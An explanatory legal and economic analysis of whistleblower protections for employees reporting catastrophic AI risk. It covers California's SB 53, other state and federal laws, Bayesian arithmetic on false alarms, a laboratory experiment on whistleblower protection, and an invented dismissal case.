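# Misuse, false alarms and excess reports under broad whistleblower standards for catastrophic AI risk

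## The laws, the terms and the three worries

A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger through certain channels. The core case in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, is an employee who notices that his employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could fire him for it, his colleagues would learn to keep quiet. Private employers in the United States can otherwise dismiss most staff for nearly any reason, so the protection is an exception, and legislators have to decide how broad to make it.

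Artificial intelligence makes that decision harder, because the people who build advanced AI systems may see a danger that no statute yet prohibits. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, since the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. California responded in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, and a federal bill is pending. Since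 then, people have argued about how sure the employee must be, how specific the report must be and how serious the danger must be, and whether loose standards invite abuse.

### The working parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, which may be only employees or also contractors, former staff and board members. It must also specify what they may report, which may be only breaches of law or also dangers that break no law. It lists who may receive a report, usually a government agency or a manager and seldom a journalist. It also sets a belief standard, which is what the person reporting must believe and on what grounds. A report that meets all four requirements is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it.

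Two belief standards recur, and neither requires the employee to be right. Good faith requires only an honest belief, whether or not the evidence would persuade anyone else. Reasonable belief also requires that a person with the same knowledge and training could hold that belief. California calls this "reasonable cause to believe".

The last part is the remedy, a retaliation complaint that an employee can bring if the employer punishes them anyway. The complaint is about the job rather than the danger, so its outcome does not show whether the danger was real. The employer's main answer is the same-action defence, which requires proof that it would have taken the same step without the disclosure.

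### What SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Most of the act concerns transparency. Developers must publish certain safety documents, report serious incidents to the state and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules are in a new chapter of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2. They apply to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A few duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The whistleblower chapter uses the wider term "foundation model" where the transparency rules use "frontier model", so it also covers a frontier developer's smaller systems. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told an Assembly committee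 that the whistleblower protections cover smaller models, according to a CalMatters transcript.

The definition of catastrophic risk has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident a model must be doing one of the following:

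- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

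Besides having reason to suspect such a risk, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of that risk. The chapter defines neither adjective. "Substantial" seems to add little, given that the risk already has to involve more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars. "Specific" probably narrows the standard more, since it would seem to exclude a general unease about powerful AI and require a particular system, test result or decision. An employee who instead reports that the developer has violated the act's transparency rules need not show any danger.

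Only a "covered employee" may use these provisions, meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) that causes injury or property damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* offers two readings of the definition, and a court may have to choose between them. The broad reading could cover anyone involved in information security, because a security engineer is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights. The narrow reading could cover only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk.

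The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Section 1107.1 does not protect an engineer who gives the same facts to a newspaper. Two terms on the list are unclear. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, asks whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and whether the Attorney General is California's or the nation's (Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

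The chapter contains both belief standards. Protection from retaliation depends on reasonable cause to believe. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee may use on a good-faith belief alone. The company must update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. LawAI identified the gap between the two standards. An employee who honestly believes in a danger but lacks grounds that would satisfy a court may file an anonymous internal report. If her name then leaks and her manager demotes her, she has no claim under section 1107.1(a).

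In court, the employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove the same-action defence by "clear and convincing evidence", which is a heavier burden than the employee's. A judge can order the developer to hold off on punishment while the case runs, and must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. The order cannot stop discipline for unrelated conduct. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees under the act, but it is less clear what else they can collect. LawAI assumes damages are available, while Luskin objects that the text does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. According to LawAI, the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation.

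Nobody outside government yet knows how many employees have used these rules. The Attorney General's first annual summary of covered employees' reports is due from 1 January 2027.

### How the text narrowed

The bill's thresholds moved in both directions as it was revised. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) in April covered "critical risks", with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments that cut the figure from 100 people to 50, which made more dangers reportable. The text at that stage protected an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The words "specific and substantial danger" were added later.

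Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments between 2 and 5 September limited protection to employees in safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes. Wiener was asked to explain the late amendments just after the bill passed, and said he could not recall the details. In reply to a follow-up email asking who had been involved, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

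### The older California statute

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects more people than SB 53 because it covers employees in every industry. They can report to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. Unlike SB 53, Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law.

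LawAI's guide gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little effort to get round its safeguards, the model will give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Before SB 53, a tester who took those results to the state had no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release broke some law. Section 1107.1 now protects a tester who does this, if their job is to assess such risks.

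SB 53 also created new legal duties, and any employee may report breaches of them under section 1102.5. SB 53 does not protect a sales manager at a frontier developer who warns the Attorney General of a catastrophic risk, but under section 1102.5 the manager can report that the company published a materially false statement about that risk, or failed to report a critical safety incident within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. Much of the practical breadth of California law comes from reports under section 1102.5, which critics of SB 53's narrowness sometimes overlook.

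### The federal bill and the other states

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed protections for particular industries, including railways and food processing, but none for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that might let someone, including a foreign entity, steal, hack or otherwise acquire AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law in the development or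 use of AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. Luskin, who prefers it to SB 53, says it requires only that employees "act in good faith". According to The Legal 500, however, the standard is reasonable belief, which is stricter. Commentators on whistleblowing often use the two phrases interchangeably.

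Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection defeats. The bill was still pending on 5 November and will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Grassley would have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority.

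New York's legislature passed its own frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, the state chose instead to rely on its existing whistleblower law for AI workers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law, with a looser belief standard than New York's.

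| Law | Who may report | What, besides any breach of law | Belief standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Nothing | Reasonable cause to believe |
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Covered employees | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe |
| SB 53, internal channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | The same danger | Good faith |
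| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois' general law | Any employee | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith |
| Federal AI bill (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security lapses; failure to respond to a specific danger | Reasonable belief |

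Under SB 53 the breach must be of the act itself, and under the federal bill it must be of federal law. SB 53 is the outlier in this table. The general laws of New York and Illinois already protect warnings about danger without setting a minimum number of casualties, and they cover bakers and bus mechanics as well as AI engineers.

### Three worries, and who has voiced them

The first worry is that weak performers will use the law to avoid being fired. An employee who expects dismissal files a safety report, and any later dismissal looks like retaliation, which the employer must disprove by clear and convincing evidence. The second is that employees will leak trade secrets under the pretext of whistleblowing. The third is that regulators will receive so many speculative reports that they miss the serious ones, because triage, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate, refer or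 close, takes expert time that an agency may not have.

In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups raised the worry about trade secrets with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wrote that the whistleblower chapter "needs additional protection against abuse", citing developers' trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They thought that even a rule limited to people who assess or manage critical risk would cover too many, since it might include everyone who tests a model. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI made a similar argument, although his group co-sponsored SB 53. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law covers too many people, the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way" becomes very high, and he named trade secrets as the laboratories' concern.

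LawAI, which favours stronger protection, gave the most concrete version of this worry. It argued that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights and algorithms by hiring away one employee who had access to them. This is a sound objection to a law that does not limit who can receive disclosures, but it barely applies to SB 53, which does not include competitors among the permitted recipients.

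The other two worries are hard to find in print. The letters from the Chamber of Commerce coalition and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, do not mention poor performers or overloaded regulators, at least as the Assembly committee reproduced them. The coalition's word "abuse" could include an employee dodging dismissal, but the harms it listed were all to secrets and reputation. The nearest thing to a published concern about excess reports is LawAI's remark that developers have a reason to tell staff which incidents they have already reported to the state, because this avoids "over-zealous reporting" to the Attorney General. Both worries deserve an answer on their merits, because employees could plainly do what they describe, but neither should be taken as the AI industry's documented position.

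A recent dismissal shows why the worry about shielding is hard to settle from outside. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. An outsider who knows only the order of events cannot tell whether the company's stated reason was real or a pretext.

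### The complaint that the law is too narrow

Far more of the published criticism is that SB 53's protections are too narrow. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing of the bill "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to qualify. LawAI noted that, under the act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths is not severe enough to report as a danger. A model that threatened hundreds of people through separate channels and at different times might not meet the "single incident" requirement. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count at any scale. The expert group that Newsom convened before the bill had suggested wider protections that drew on "good faith" reporting of risks in fields such as cybersecurity.

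Some of this criticism overstates the law's limits. The San Francisco Public Press describes SB 53 as protecting most reports only after death or injury has occurred. That requirement comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which jobs are covered and what developers must report. The clause that protects employees covers dangers, which exist before any harm occurs. Rosenberg also speaks of having to "demonstrably prove" the damage, but the law requires reasonable cause to believe. Her underlying point still holds, because the employee must form a defensible view that the harm would exceed 50 people or a billion dollars, and there is little statistical record of AI failures to base it on.

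The Chamber of Progress and Luskin criticized successive versions of the same definition. The Chamber called it "overly expansive and ambiguous", while Luskin calls it too demanding and also ambiguous. They can agree that it is ambiguous because a law's breadth, meaning how many people and subjects it covers, is separate from its vagueness, meaning how hard it is to tell beforehand whether it covers a given report.

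Section 1102.5 is broad and fairly clear, because it covers every employee and every law, and a lawyer can usually look up whether a law forbids the conduct. The federal bill is also broad, but it is vague because reasonable people will differ on whether a company responded "appropriately" to a danger. SB 53's danger clause is both narrow and vague. It covers few employees and a short list of harms, and the limits of both are uncertain. A rule that protected only reports of a missed filing deadline would be narrow and clear, but it would catch very little. Narrowing a law therefore does not necessarily make it clearer. The September amendments reduced the number of people who could claim protection but left it unclear who still qualified.

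### Five kinds of report

Regulators receive at least five kinds of report, and a law can treat each differently. People arguing about abuse tend to count every report that produces no result as a bad one.

A report can be true and serious, like the tester's evidence in LawAI's example of help with a biological weapon. It can be true but minor, as when a developer publishes a required document a week late, which violates SB 53 but endangers no one. It can be honestly mistaken, as when an engineer finds logs in which a model appears to deceive its monitors and does not know that colleagues set up a test to provoke that behaviour. It can be unverifiable, like a warning that a system still in training will be able to evade its developer's control. An investigator may be unable to confirm or refute that before the system exists, and if the company changes course, nobody will ever be able to.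 Or it can be made in bad faith, by an employee who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true.

The belief standards treat these reports differently. A good-faith standard protects every honest reporter, including careless ones. A reasonable-belief standard protects an honestly mistaken engineer if a colleague with the same logs and training could have reached the same conclusion, but not if a quick check would have corrected her mistake. Neither standard protects a report made in bad faith. An unverifiable forecast can meet either standard if it has some basis.

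A report is substantiated when the body that investigated it confirms all or part of it. An unsubstantiated report may be mistaken, unverifiable or dishonest, or it may be true but beyond the investigator's means to confirm. A "false alarm" is a report of a danger that does not exist, whether the person reporting it is sincere or lying. So a regulator that confirms one report in ten has not shown that the other nine came from abusers, and its records may not show that any of them did.

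Neither belief standard depends on the whistleblower's motive. An employee with a poor review and a dismissal meeting on Friday may report a danger on Thursday purely to save his job. If he honestly believes in the danger and has grounds for that belief, his report is not in bad faith, and it may be true and serious.

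## How the threshold for protection changes what a report is worth

A regulator who receives that employee's report cannot see his motive and usually cannot see the danger, but she can estimate what share of reports like his turn out to be true. That share depends partly on the law, because a lower threshold for protection brings in more reports, both true and false.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

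The chance that a report is true depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of worrying situations in which the danger is real. Employees report a share t of the real dangers, and they also report a share f of the situations that are in fact harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

chance that a report is true = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

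The chance that a report is true is the number of true reports divided by the total number of reports. Suppose employees of AI developers come across 10,000 worrying situations, of which 100 involve a real danger, a base rate of 1%. They report half of the real dangers and 2% of the harmless situations. The regulator then receives 50 true reports and 198 false alarms, so any one report has about a 20% chance of being true. These numbers and the variations on them in this table are invented.

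| Invented scenario | True reports | False alarms | Chance that a report is true | Real dangers nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 198 | 20% | 50 |
| False reports double | 50 | 396 | 11% | 50 |
| True reports double | 100 | 198 | 34% | 0 |
| Both double | 100 | 396 | 20% | 0 |
| Stricter law: half the true reports, a quarter of the false | 25 | about 50 | 34% | 75 |

At the starting point, four in five reports are false alarms, even though employees stay silent about 98% of harmless situations. This can happen without anyone lying, because harmless situations outnumber real dangers by 99 to one, and reports about just 2% of them outnumber the reports of real dangers.

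If a looser law doubles both true and false reports, the chance that a report is true stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between them. A regulator that used to hear about half of real dangers now hears about all of them, and has twice as many reports to check. So anyone who argues that a looser standard makes reports less credible is assuming that false reports increase by a larger proportion than true ones, which may well be right but needs evidence.

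The stricter law in the last row produces reports as credible as those in the third row, but employees keep quiet about 75 real dangers instead of none. A regulator who looked only at the share of reports she could confirm would rate the two laws equally.

The higher the stakes, the less credible a report has to be to deserve an investigation. If a wasted investigation costs K and a successful one brings a net gain of B, investigating pays when the chance that the report is true exceeds K ÷ (K + B). If a wasted investigation costs $200,000 and a successful one prevents $1 billion in damage (again invented figures), the break-even chance is 0.02%. Reports with an 11% chance of being true are far above that, so doubling the false alarms would not justify ignoring any reports, provided the regulator has the staff to check them all.

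### A game with an employer, an employee and a prosecutor

It is hard to tell from official records whether looser protection attracts false reports faster than true ones, because nobody can count the misconduct that stays hidden. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, therefore built a laboratory game in which they could see everything. Each round has four steps and involves an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who makes no decisions and can only be harmed.

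1. The employer learns whether her employee is a strong or a weak performer and decides whether to misbehave. Misbehaviour earns her 50 points. It costs the third party 70, or 50 if the prosecutor detects it.
2. The employee decides whether to report her. He chooses separately for the case in which she misbehaved and the case in which she did not, so he is never in doubt about the facts.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether a report has arrived and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth, and an employer caught misbehaving pays a fine of 60.
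4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, unless he has protection. He earns 40 points if he stays and nothing if he goes.

A strong employee produces 80 points for the employer, a weak one 30 and a replacement 70. The employer therefore gains 40 points by replacing a weak employee but loses 10 by replacing a strong one, including when she does it in revenge for a report. Without protection, a weak employee can expect to lose his job whatever he does. If a report brings protection, he has a reason to file one whether or not there is anything to report.

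Compared with doing nothing, the prosecutor loses 20 points on a wasted investigation and gains 10 on a successful one. By the formula above, investigating is worthwhile for him only if the report has at least a two-thirds chance of being true.

The researchers varied the conditions under which the employee was protected from dismissal. In one treatment he had no protection, and in a second any report protected him. In a third he was protected only if the prosecutor investigated his report, and in a fourth only if the investigation also confirmed the misbehaviour.

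In *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an early version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider named the two ends of this range. A "belief-based" law protects an employee for what he believed when he reported, even if the allegation later proves wrong. A "fact-based" law protects him only after an investigation or a court has confirmed the allegation. They classed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on corporate fraud passed after the Enron scandal, as belief-based, and German and French law, as it then stood, as fact-based. Good faith and reasonable belief, the two standards in SB 53, are both belief-based.

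The treatment that protects any report is more lenient than SB 53, though, because an employee who lies in the game always keeps his job, whereas neither of SB 53's standards covers a report made in bad faith. The treatment corresponds to a law under which nobody can prove that a reporter lied.

### What the students did

The 2020 version covers 648 students at the University of Hamburg. Each took part in a single treatment and played 30 rounds with changing partners. Pay averaged 21 euros. The instructions avoided words such as "misbehaviour" and "whistleblowing". Employers chose between "circle" and "triangle", and everyone knew that a fictitious law forbade triangle because it harmed the third party.

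Mechtenberg and colleagues predicted from theory that prosecutors would investigate whenever they received a report, and only then. If any report brought protection, weak employees would file false reports, but strong employees would also report more misbehaviour, so employers would misbehave less. The table shows the actual results. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for weak employees, or employers with weak employees, and the second is for strong ones.

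| | No protection | Any report protects | Report must lead to an investigation | Investigation must confirm the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who report misbehaviour | 76% / 64% | 97% / 89% | 90% / 81% | 92% / 80% |
| Employees who report when there is none | 23% / 14% | 81% / 38% | 72% / 27% | 19% / 5% |
| Share of reports that are true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Share of reports investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
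| Employers who misbehave | 38% / 42% | 39% / 56% | 31% / 56% | 20% / 46% |

Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the strong employees who reported them, compared with 1% of those who didn't, and many employees stayed silent about real misbehaviour. When any report brought protection, both strong and weaker employees reported far more of this misbehaviour, as supporters of protection want.

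False reports grew faster than true ones. Averaged over weak and strong employees, the share of misbehaviour reported rose by about a third, from 70% to 93%, while the share of innocent employers reported more than tripled, from about 19% to 60%. The critics' assumption therefore held in this laboratory experiment.

Prosecutors then investigated only 65% of reports instead of 93%. Although protection brought more true reports, 38% of misbehaviour escaped detection, compared with 29% without it. By a rough calculation from the rates in the table, only about 13% would have escaped if prosecutors had responded to reports as often as they did without protection and nothing else had changed. Misbehaving would then have stopped paying, since employers who gain 50 and risk a fine of 60 break even when prosecutors catch 83% of offenders. In fact, employers misbehaved no less often with protection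 than without it. The rise from 42% to 56% among those with strong employees was not statistically significant.

### Why the explanation changed between versions

The researchers have explained prosecutors' reluctance to investigate in different ways. In March 2017 Mechtenberg and colleagues wrote that fraudulent claims "dilute prosecutors' incentives to investigate, and thereby hamper deterrence", and concluded that fact-based protection worked better. Two months later they used this to question the advice of the G20 and other international bodies to make protection easy to get. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider still blamed these claims, which they now called "non-meritorious". By January 2020 they held that such claims were only part of the explanation.

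The results for these four treatments are the same in each version, but the comparison is different. In 2018 the researchers compared the treatment in which any report brings protection with the one in which an investigation must confirm it. When confirmation was required, false reports were much rarer and prosecutors investigated 79% of reports instead of 65%. But the two treatments differ in several ways, including when the employer finds out about the report, so the fall in false reports may not fully explain the rise in investigations, although that was the natural explanation.

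The 2020 version instead compares the two treatments in the right-hand columns of the table, which differ only in whether protection requires the investigation to find misbehaviour. Adding this requirement removed the incentive to lie, and the share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both treatments. Reports in the strictest treatment were also slightly more reliable than reports made without any protection, but prosecutors investigated fewer of them.

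The researchers also replaced their tests on each participant's average behaviour with regressions that allow for similarities within a session, and swapped two side experiments for a new pair. The abstract of the final article (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider 2020, *European Economic Review*) attributes the missing gains mainly to prosecutors being "less inclined to investigate" when protection is in place, and does not mention false claims.

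The later explanation is based on the cleaner comparison, but false reports probably still played some part. Only 58% of reports in the most lenient treatment were true, below the two-thirds that made investigating worthwhile for a prosecutor who cared only about his own points. Mechtenberg and colleagues calculated in 2018 that investigating made sense there only for a prosecutor who gave the third party's losses at least 22% of the weight he gave his own. Generosity did predict who investigated, as participants who split money equally with a stranger in a separate exercise were 27 percentage points more likely to follow up a report than those who kept it all.

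Prosecutors in that treatment also seem to have become less willing to investigate. They investigated 73% of reports in the first ten rounds and 57% in the last ten, while weak employees' false reports rose from 77% to 90%. There was no such drift without protection. If prosecutors were learning whom to trust, one would expect a gap between treatments to open in the later rounds, but the 2020 analysis found none between the two it compared. Each of those treatments had only four sessions, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

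Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports whenever a protection scheme exists, even if few of the reports are false. If regulators react in the same way, raising the threshold for protection would not restore their attention to reports. Showing them how often past reports proved true would be easier.

### Weak employees, and investigators who make mistakes

In the new pair of treatments, a replacement was no more productive than a weak employee, so employers had no business reason to dismiss anyone. Without protection, false reports became rare, at 6% for weak employees and 5% for strong ones. When any report brought protection, the rates rose to 61% and 48%, though they should have stayed low if false reports come mainly from people about to lose their jobs.

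The figure for strong employees is puzzling, since those who kept quiet almost never lost their jobs. In the original treatment, 10 of the 44 students who played a strong employee with an innocent employer always reported her, and 16 never did. The ten were more averse to risk on average, so they may have reported to insure themselves against an unlikely dismissal, especially since reporting was free.

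In this setting, protection reduced misbehaviour among employers with weak employees from 50% to 32%, a statistically significant drop, although prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports, down from 94%. Protection can therefore still deter some misbehaviour when prosecutors become less responsive to reports.

The results of the strictest treatment favour fact-based protection, but investigators in that treatment never made a mistake. Far fewer employees reported innocent employers than when any report brought protection, and employees still reported most misbehaviour. The 2018 version includes a variant in which investigators missed 30% of the misbehaviour they looked into, so an honest employee could lose his job if they failed to confirm his report. True reports fell slightly, from 92% to 86% for weak employees and from 80% to 76% for strong ones, which could be chance. Misbehaviour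 rose from 20% to 32% among employers with weak employees and from 46% to 65% among those with strong ones, both with p-values of about 0.05.

Confirming a real report also takes time. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite *Heinisch v. Germany*, in which a geriatric nurse lost her job after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. The game replaces those years with a few seconds between screens, so it leaves out much of the burden that fact-based protection places on an honest employee.

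### Models of false reporting, with and without rewards

In theory, the outcome could be worse than it was in the laboratory. The game has an equilibrium in which reports contain no information. Weak employees always report, strong employees never do, the prosecutor never investigates, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is the extreme version of what critics fear, a regulator swamped by worthless reports. The students did not reach this equilibrium, since prosecutors followed up most reports even in the most lenient treatment.

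In a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, which Mechtenberg and colleagues discuss as the closest to their own, a prosecutor has a reason not to follow reports too closely. If he investigates only when somebody has reported, the employer can infer from an investigation that she has an informer, and she can retaliate. He can give the informer cover by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not investigating after one. A regulator of AI developers could provide the same cover with routine inspections, which matters when a safety team is so small that its members can guess who spoke.

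Economists have also studied state rewards for reports, which some American programmes pay. Bigus and Momsen's survey *Whistleblowing* (2023) finds that rewards give employees stronger incentives to expose misconduct but may have unwarranted side effects. One is false or even fabricated claims, for which Mechtenberg and colleagues cite Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), among other works. They cite Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo's *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2017) for a possible remedy, which is to fine false reporters heavily enough to deter them. However, they mention this remedy only for claims that are easy to recognize as fraudulent, which forecasts about unfinished AI systems seldom are.

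Experiments have tested rewards more than false claims. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that money increased whistleblowing, but their design did not allow for false claims.

A reward appeals to anyone who wants money, while protection from dismissal is worth most to someone who expects to be dismissed. The American securities and tax programmes, as Mechtenberg and colleagues describe them, pay nothing for a claim found to be fraudulent, so a liar profits only if the investigators err. Protection based on the reporter's belief, however, begins before anyone has investigated. Research on rewards therefore applies poorly to SB 53, which offers no reward, so a dishonest reporter can gain only by keeping his job.

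### From students to engineers

False reporting was almost certainly more common in the Hamburg game than it would be in a real workplace. A student lied by choosing an option on a screen, once, in front of strangers, whereas an engineer who invents a danger has to describe it to people who can check the logs, and she risks her reputation in a small industry. Mechtenberg and colleagues accept that false claims are likely to be rarer outside the laboratory, because they may damage the job prospects and social standing of the employee who makes them.

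A false report also protects an employee less in California than it did in the Hamburg game. Protection in the game is absolute, whereas an employer under SB 53 can still dismiss a weak performer if it proves the same-action defence. The defence is hard to prove, but a weak employee cannot count on the employer failing.

Other differences make the game too optimistic. In the two main treatments, 40% to 48% of employers misbehaved, which is a high base rate. If employees reported dangerous and harmless situations at the same rates as these students, but only 1% of situations were dangerous, about 4% of reports would be true without protection and under 2% with it. A regulator would then spend nearly all her time on false alarms. But she would have far more at stake than the student prosecutors, who gained 10 points for catching an offender and lost 20 for a wasted search. At the invented costs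 used earlier, even a 2% chance that a report is true would be a hundred times the break-even level.

The game differs most from an AI laboratory in what the employee knows. The students always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report in the data is a lie. No student could be honestly mistaken, as an engineer might be, or report a forecast that can't be verified. A lower threshold for protection would probably bring in many people with weak evidence who now keep quiet because they are unsure. Their reports would be true less often than those of confident colleagues, even with everyone acting in good faith. The experiment did not measure how many such people there are or how often they would be right, which would require giving employees ambiguous evidence.

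Uncertainty also undermines the case for fact-based protection. Honest students kept reporting under the strictest rule because they knew that an investigation would prove them right. An engineer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model can evade its developer's control lacks that certainty, but a regulator would still want to hear from her, given the harm at stake. If the law protected her only once the danger was confirmed, she would expect a four-in-five chance of going unprotected, even if investigators never made a mistake.

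## Reporting a danger to avoid dismissal for poor performance

Whether a safety report saves a weak employee's job under SB 53 depends heavily on what his manager wrote down before he made it.

Joan, an invented engineer, tests models at a frontier developer in San Francisco. On 3 March her annual review rates her below expectations because she delivered two evaluations late and a third contained errors. On 17 March her manager puts her on a 60-day improvement plan. On 2 April she writes to the Attorney General that a model due for release in May gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and that she got around its safeguards in an afternoon. On 20 May the company dismisses her for missing the plan's goals, and she sues.

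| Step | Who must prove it | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Joan | Her job description, her test logs, her letter to the Attorney General |
| Employer's knowledge | Joan | Emails, chat messages and meeting invitations from April and May |
| Contributing factor | Joan, on the balance of probabilities | The dates, and any change in how her manager treated her after 2 April |
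| Same-action defence | The company, by clear and convincing evidence | The March review, the improvement plan, the files of colleagues with similar ratings |

### The report, and who knew about it

Joan's letter probably qualifies as a protected disclosure. Her job is to assess catastrophic risk, the Attorney General is a permitted recipient, and her test logs give her grounds for believing in the danger. It makes no difference that she was also afraid of losing her job. The company could still argue that a competent tester would have repeated the test before writing to the state. Her poor review might support that argument, because it already includes an accusation of careless work.

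She must also show that someone involved in dismissing her knew about or suspected the report. If the Attorney General's office kept her name confidential and she told nobody at work, she may have no case, even if her report was true.

An employee who reports a danger only to save her job therefore has to let her managers know she reported it. She can send the report directly to them, which SB 53 also protects. An anonymous report would do little to protect her unless she plans to reveal later that she made it. Anyone estimating how many reports are attempts to avoid dismissal could reasonably start with the signed ones.

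### Why timing helps the employee

Joan's report only has to be a contributing factor in her dismissal, not the main reason for it. The US Supreme Court considered this test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a recent strong review, and said it was cutting costs. The Court held unanimously that Murray did not have to prove that UBS acted with retaliatory intent.

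That ruling does not bind a California court applying SB 53, but the tests are similar. In 2025, however, an appeals court threw out the jury's verdict for Murray because the trial judge had told jurors that a factor could count if it merely tended to affect the decision. The appeals court required a factor that actually contributed to the decision.

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for a report, so employees rely on timing as evidence. A statute lets federal employees establish that a disclosure was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of it and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. Joan has no such statute, but if she were dismissed seven weeks after her letter, the timing would still help her case.

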